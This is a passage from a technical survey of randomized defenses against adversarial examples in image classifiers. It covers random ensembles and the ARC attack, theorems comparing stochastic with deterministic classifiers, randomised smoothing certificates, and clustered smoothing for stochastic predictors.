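- For an image inside the band that h₁ gets right, the attacker used to earn 1 − λ by moving it across the boundary. Against the mixture, the same move fools only h₁ and earns α − λ. Leaving the image alone earns 1 − α, because h₂ already mislabels it. Both are less than 1 − λ.
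- An image outside the band was safe before. The attacker can now move it into the band, where h₂ gets it wrong, but this earns 1 − α − λ, which is negative.

This argument requires a penalty λ on attacks. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.95, the attacker's score for an image inside the band falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. As λ approaches zero, α has to approach 1 and the gain disappears. If λ is zero, no value of α meets the theorem's condition.

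To test the idea, Pinot and colleagues adversarially trained one network, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples against the first. The mixture used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, under 100 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On clean images, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for adversarial training alone. With only two networks, the attack could compute the average gradient exactly, so the mixture's higher accuracy under attack was not due to the attack sampling the networks too few times.

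### Exact averaging can still miss the attack

However, the gain was not real. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that an attack on a random ensemble can fail even when it averages the gradient exactly.

Suppose two equally likely classifiers have margins 1 − δ₁ and 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are now the two coordinates of a single change to the input, and the attacker can make a change of length up to 1.2. Changing only the first coordinate, by 1.2, lowers the first margin to −0.2, so half the draws give the wrong label. An attack that follows the average gradient instead changes both coordinates equally, by about 0.85 each. This leaves both margins at about 0.15, so both classifiers still give the right label. Robust accuracy measured with this attack would be 100%, but the true figure is 50%.

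A longer search would not help in this example. The attack maximizes the average cross-entropy loss, which is higher at the halfway point (0.62), where no classifier is fooled, than at the point that fools one classifier (0.56).

For ensembles of linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that each step of the averaged attack is the same as a PGD step against a single classifier that may not belong to the ensemble. The attack may therefore fail even when an adversarial change exists. Because of this weakness, training that makes the members' gradients point in different directions can make an ensemble look more robust than it is.

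The ARC attack goes through the ensemble's members one at a time, starting with the most likely. It finds the direction that would fool the current member, adds enough of it to the change built up so far, and rescales the result to the size limit. It keeps the new change only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers, ARC is proven to find an adversarial change if one exists and every member labels the clean image correctly. On CIFAR-10, with five network designs, ARC reduced the robust accuracy of ensembles trained by the 2020 method to below that of a single adversarially trained network.

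This matters for the averaged-gradient tests described earlier, especially when the draws are very different classifiers, like the 900 paths of hierarchical random switching. Evaluators should also attack individual draws of such a defence, then count how many new draws misclassify each resulting image.

### How much can a random ensemble gain?

Dbouk and Shanbhag followed up with a theory of these ensembles. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider two classifiers with worst-case error rates e₁ and e₂. Let q be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. Choosing at random beats the better classifier exactly when

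q > |e₁ − e₂|.

The best mixture is then half and half, with an error of

½(e₁ + e₂ − q).

If the two error rates are 50% and 54% and q is 10%, the mixture's error is 47%. If q is only 3%, the mixture's error is 50.5%, which is higher than 50%, so the defender should always use the better classifier.

The 2020 ensemble was a poor candidate because its second network had no robustness of its own. This alone shows that the reported 55% was too high. Take the 42% robust accuracy of the first network at face value. On those images the attacker can aim at the second network, so the mixture is right 80% of the time. On the remaining 58% the attacker can aim at the first, so the mixture is right at most 20% of the time. The total cannot exceed

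0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.45.

If the members of a larger ensemble have error rates e₁, e₂, e₃, ..., from lowest to highest, the error of any random mixture is at least the smallest of e₁, e₂/2, e₃/3, ..., and at most the error of the worst member. With four networks that each have an error of 51%, the lower limit is about 13%, so the mixture's robust accuracy is at most about 87%.

Actual gains are far smaller, because a change that fools one network usually fools the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag built random ensembles by adding one network at a time and training each new network on attacks against the whole ensemble, itself included. The table gives the ensembles' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For the random ensembles, the attack was a version of ARC. The last column is for an established method that trains four networks and averages their outputs.

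| Network design | One network | One of four, chosen at random | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-layer residual network | 42.0% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| 18-layer residual network | 48.7% | 52.1% | 52.2% |

Random choice can bring a gain of three to four points, most of which does not require special training. Four 18-layer networks that were adversarially trained from different random starting weights reached 51.4% when the ensemble chose among them at random. The deterministic average of the four is just as robust, so randomness adds no robustness here that a deterministic classifier could not have. It does save computation, because the random choice runs only one network per answer instead of four.

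An appended random input r defines an unlimited number of classifiers, so the lower limit on the error falls to zero and is uninformative. Robustness depends on how often different draws of r fail on different perturbations to the input. Because the draws share nearly all their weights, they probably fail on the same perturbations more often than separately trained networks do.

### When can a deterministic classifier do as well?

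*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) addresses conflicting results about randomness. It gives conditions under which a random ensemble is more robust than every classifier in the set from which it draws. But it shows that when there are only two classes, for any stochastic classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust, though it may be outside the set from which the stochastic classifier draws.

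For any stochastic classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier has the same or lower worst-case error. Let p(x) be the probability that the stochastic classifier labels image x "frog" rather than "toad". Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers "frog" when p(x) is above t. Suppose an attacker can lower p no further than 0.7 for some picture of a frog. The stochastic classifier's worst-case error on that picture is 0.3. The threshold classifier fails if t is 0.7 or higher, which is true of 30% of thresholds. The same reasoning works for toads, where the attacker tries to raise p. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers therefore have the same worst-case error as the stochastic one, so at least one of them must do as well or better.

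The deterministic replacement may take a lot of computation. For a random ensemble, it is a weighted vote, which requires running every member. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe a set of deterministic classifiers large enough to contain the replacement when the randomness is noise on the input or the parameters. With an appended r, estimating p(x) would take many draws of r.

This is compatible with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, in which a mixture beats any deterministic classifier, because their attacker is penalized for each attack. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.6 and the attacker can lower p for a frog from 1 to 0.5. Against the stochastic classifier, the attack would score 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on average, so it is not worthwhile. Against the threshold classifiers, the attacker knows in advance whether the change will work. It works for half the thresholds and scores 1 − 0.6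 = 0.4 each time, an average of 0.2 over all thresholds. Randomness thus deters an attacker who is penalized for attempts that may fail. Without the penalty, this advantage disappears.

The limits on random ensembles compare a mixture only with its own members, so they are consistent with both theorems. Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues similarly compares networks of one fixed design. In both cases, a larger deterministic network might do as well as the random one.

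With three or more classes, a stochastic classifier can be more robust than every deterministic one, even when attacks carry no penalty. For example, suppose three images with different labels lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.55. The attacker can move any two images to the same point, such as their midpoint, but cannot bring all three together, because the centre is 0.58 from each corner. A deterministic classifier has to give each shared point one label, so it can protect at most one of the three images, and its error is at least two-thirds. A stochastic classifier that picks between the two possible labels at each shared point with equal probability has a worst-case error of one-half on every image.

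Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, note that most earlier theory covers only two classes. They use graph theory to study problems with more classes and conclude that randomness can play a crucial role. How much this matters for photographs depends on how often allowed changes can make images of different classes identical. This is probably rare at 8/255, because people still recognise most images altered by that amount. If so, most errors on these images come from the network's limits, and a better deterministic network could also reduce them.

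### Certificates from noise on the image

Unlike the game-theoretic results, which show only when randomness can help, randomised smoothing (the majority vote described earlier over noisy copies of an image) gives guarantees for particular images. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter named the method and proved its exact guarantee in 2019. The Gaussian noise added to each pixel value has standard deviation σ.

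Suppose a noisy copy of the image gets the label "frog" with probability p. After any change δ to the image, that probability is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ is again the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, because the change then pushes the whole cloud of noisy copies straight towards it. "Frog" keeps more than half of the votes, and therefore wins, as long as

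‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. No attack within that distance can change the winning label, however much the attacker knows. But the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows changes of length up to 1.74, far outside the radius. If the attacker may alter every pixel value, the certificate covers changes of only about 1.5/255 each.

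The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of draws, which limits the radius. If the classifier outputs "frog" on all 100 draws, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With 10,000 unanimous draws, the radius is 3.2σ.

This certificate is for the vote over unlimited draws. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give one for single-draw decisions. The probability of any label changes by at most

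2Φ( ‖δ‖/(2σ) ) − 1.

With σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.1 can therefore lower accuracy by at most 16 percentage points. The formula holds whatever the classifier does with the noisy image, because no later computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart (the data processing inequality).

The bound for single draws also implies a certificate for the vote, but it is weaker than the exact smoothing radius. For a winning label with p = 0.9, the bound certifies the vote up to a distance of 0.26, compared with 0.32 for the exact radius.

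Pinot and colleagues report a clean accuracy above 82% on CIFAR-10, together with a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against changes of length 0.5, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. That length equals 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

### Noise at an intermediate layer

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues published an earlier certificate in 2019, derived from differential privacy, which adds noise to an analysis so that its result reveals little about any one person's data. In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) extended this line of work to many kinds of noise, added at any layer.

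Suppose Gaussian noise enters at an intermediate layer, where the activations are h(x). The attacker changes the image, but the noise has to hide the resulting change in the activations. The length that counts is therefore ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ rather than ‖δ‖. If the earlier layers can stretch a change by at most a factor L, the certified radius for the vote becomes

σ Φ⁻¹(p) / L.

The later layers do not affect the guarantee, again because of the data processing inequality. L has to be a proven upper bound that holds for every allowed change, not a typical value measured on a few images, because the attacker will look for the direction that the earlier layers stretch most.

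If the hidden noise has a standard deviation of 1 and p is 0.9, the certificate covers shifts of up to 1.28 in the activations. If the noise comes after one layer that stretches changes by a factor of at most 5, the certified radius in the image is 1.28/5 ≈ 0.26. If it comes after three such layers, the simplest bound on the stretch is L = 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and the radius shrinks to 0.01. This bound grows exponentially with depth. The true stretch may be much smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, but a tighter bound is harder to prove.

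Adding the noise near the end of the network reduces the compute needed for repeated draws, but it leaves more layers that can amplify a change to the input before the noise is added. Larger activations can also weaken the certificate. With 100 unanimous draws, the certified radius is at most 1.5σ/L, so scaling the activations up tenfold with the same noise makes L ten times larger and the largest certifiable radius ten times smaller.

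Pinot and colleagues analysed noise at any layer, but in their main experiments they added it to the image. With strong noise, a CIFAR-10 network kept 58.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at about 8/255, compared with 45.6% for adversarial training. The attack averaged over 80 draws of the noise, and they acknowledge that averaging over many more would weaken the result. The attack also seems to have been weak, since it left an undefended network with 38.4% accuracy, while the PGD attacks described earlier leave such networks with about 5% or less. The certificates do not depend on any of these attacks.

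### Why an appended random input gets no certificate by itself

These proofs apply only if there is noise in every direction in which an attack can move the activations. Appending r to h(x) does not add noise to h(x). The next layer could give r zero weight, and then even a tiny change in h(x) might change the predicted label for every draw of r.

The same problem can remain after the next layer computes W_h h + W_r r, because 64 random numbers give noise in at most 64 directions. If the layer has 256 units, an attack can shift their values in the other 192 directions, where there is no noise.

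A robustness guarantee can depend mostly on the direction with the least noise. Suppose the random input adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to one unit and none to a second, and an attack shifts them by 0.5 and 0.01. The noise hides the first shift fairly well, but the later layers might depend only on the second unit and change the label when it moves by 0.01, so nothing is guaranteed. If the second unit also had noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, its shift would equal one standard deviation. The combined shift would then be √(0.5² + 1²), or 1.12 standard deviations, and the probability of any label could change by at most 42 percentage points.

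A network with an appended r can have a robustness certificate under extra conditions. One case is when the next layer has no more units than r has numbers and W_r produces noise in every direction. The certificate then also requires a bound on how much the earlier layers and W_h can stretch changes in their inputs. Another case is a two-class network with noise at the last layer, where only the margin matters. If w·r has standard deviation s and an attack can move the noiseless margin by at most Δ, the probability of an error rises by at most 2Φ(Δ/(2s)) − 1. This is slightly tighter than the bound of Eustratiadis and colleagues given earlier. Both bounds apply to single-draw decisions, not to the majority vote.

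### Fixing the draws in advance

A defender could also sample t values of r once and always classify by majority vote over those values. This makes the classifier deterministic, so attackers gain nothing by submitting the same image again. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can preserve robustness.

Call an image safe if every allowed change leaves the share of wrong draws below ½ − η, for some chosen η between 0 and ½. Let N be the number of altered versions of an image that the attacker can submit, which must be finite. The theorem sets

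t = (100/η²) · ln(N/κ).

With probability at least 1 − κ over the choice of the fixed draws, the vote's worst-case error is then at most the share of unsafe images plus κ. The logarithm comes from requiring the vote to be right on all N versions at once, because the attacker can now search for a version on which these fixed draws do badly.

Digital images do have finitely many versions, but their number, N, is enormous. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so N is about 17³⁰⁷². With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the theorem requires 87 million draws. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly reduces this to about 440,000, which is still impractical. The result shows that fixed draws can work in principle, but it doesn't justify using only ten or a hundred.

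Fixing the draws may also increase the error. If the stochastic classifier's worst-case error averages 20%, as many as half the images could be unsafe at η = 0.1. In the triangle example, the worst-case error is exactly one-half on every image, so no image is safe and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested the idea on a network whose first layer uses random filters. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and compared their majority vote with that of one network using 30 fresh sets of filters. On CIFAR-10, the fixed version kept 63.0% accuracy under PGD and the fresh version 62.5%. However, the 11 networks had separately trained weights, which the theorem does not assume, so they form an ordinary ensemble. The attacks also look unreliable, because AutoAttack left the fixed version with 67.0% accuracy and the one-step FGSM attack left it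 with 66.0%. AutoAttack is a set of four strong attacks and should do more damage than a single step.

### Smoothing a function that is already stochastic

A more practical way to certify a network with an appended r is to add Gaussian noise to the image as well. The smoothing bound still holds when the network that receives the noisy image is itself random, provided that the distribution of r does not depend on the image. The probability p is then taken over both the noise and r.

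In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) use this property for predictions of continuous quantities, such as the path of a car. Averaging can ruin such predictions, because if another driver will either turn or wait, the average of the two paths may be one that no driver would take. Their method runs the predictor on many noisy copies of the input and groups similar outputs into clusters. It discards extreme values, averages the rest within each cluster, and returns one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to the cluster's size. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the result falls within specified regions, for every input within a given distance of the original.

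One test used 200 situations from a driving simulator, in which a car moved off only if the method being tested gave at least a 95% probability that the other driver would wait. Both vehicles went in 2.5% of cases with clustering, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with averaging that discarded extreme values without clustering. In a simulated flight between obstacles, the original random controller crashed in 36 of 100 runs and the clustered version in 10.

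A classifier does not need the clusters, because a vote over labels never produces a label halfway between two others. It can use the ordinary radius σΦ⁻¹(p), but the random input does not enlarge that radius and may shrink it. Suppose σ = 0.25 and 95% of noisy copies get the label "frog" when r is held fixed. The certified radius is then 0.41. If letting r vary lowers the share to 90%, the radius falls to 0.32.
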